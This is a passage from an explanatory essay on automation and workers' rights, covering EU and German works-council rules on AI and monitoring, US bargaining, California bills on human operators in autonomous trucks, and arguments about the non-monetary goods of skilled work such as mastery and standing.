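Workers with little leverage depend more on the law. A 2002 EU directive requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially. German law goes further. An employer must tell the works council, which employees elect, about planned machinery and AI early enough to take the council's views into account. If the technology can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, the employer needs the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board.

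The rule on monitoring covers software that records how fast each person works, so it could matter more to a warehouse picker than a say over the robots themselves. A German employer can usually still buy a machine that replaces people, but the works council can then negotiate compensation for those who lose their jobs.

American employers generally have to bargain with a union over the effects of new machinery, though not always over the decision to buy it. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. Most workers without a union have no right to a say, and may get only the 60 days' notice that federal law requires before a mass layoff at a large employer.

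### Laws that require a human operator

Some unions want the law to keep a person in autonomous vehicles. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 316, that would have required a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing over 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought regulators already had enough power to make such vehicles safe. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. A federal bill from 2025 would stop states from requiring a person on board.

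Supporters argue that an operator protects both jobs and the public. The safety argument is good while a truck is unproven and often needs help, but it gets weaker as the truck improves, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. An operator kept on mainly to preserve a job could become just as bored and be blamed for a crash in the same way.

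If the aim is to protect drivers' incomes, it would be better to say so and compare the operator's wage with other ways of helping them. For instance, a driver could handle the loading and the difficult city streets while the truck drove itself on the motorway. That would leave the driver with skilled work and more nights at home.

### The value of skilled work

People get more from work than pay. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. These can be reasons to keep a person in a job that a machine does just as well, but some are stronger reasons than others.

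Many workers care most about their livelihood, and losing it does lasting damage. A study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s found that experienced workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25% less several years later. But money can make up for lost pay, as container royalties do for dockworkers. Protecting livelihoods is therefore a strong reason to compensate workers, but a weaker reason to keep them at a particular machine.

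Money cannot make up for a worker's loss of mastery. Shneiderman's framework reserves a region for activities that people want to master, and he also values everyday competence. In Issues in Science and Technology, he objects to a robot that clears an older person's table and suggests a small dishwasher beside the table so that the person can clear it themselves. People can keep some skills as hobbies, and many still play chess although computers beat everyone. But a surgeon who loses the job can no longer operate, and may also lose a large part of who they are.

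A worker's standing depends partly on being needed. Crane operators who know that the crane would work just as well without them may lose some of their pride in the job, even if they keep the wage. Rules that preserve jobs therefore do not always preserve the standing and pride that made them worth having.

Whether these goods justify keeping someone also depends on who loses by it and what they lose. If a robot injured fewer patients than a surgeon, the surgeon's satisfaction would be no reason to expose patients to the extra risk. At a port, the only loss may be money. A yard crane operator who earns $63 an hour and moves, say, 20 containers an hour adds about $3 in wages to the cost of moving each container. A society could reasonably pay that to protect thousands of people who have spent years learning the work. It has less reason to keep the jobs once those people retire, because future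 workers can learn something else.

West Coast dockworkers made a bargain of this kind in 1960. Their union let employers mechanise, and in return employers guaranteed not to lay off established workers and paid for early retirement. Casual workers, who had no such guarantee, gained much less.
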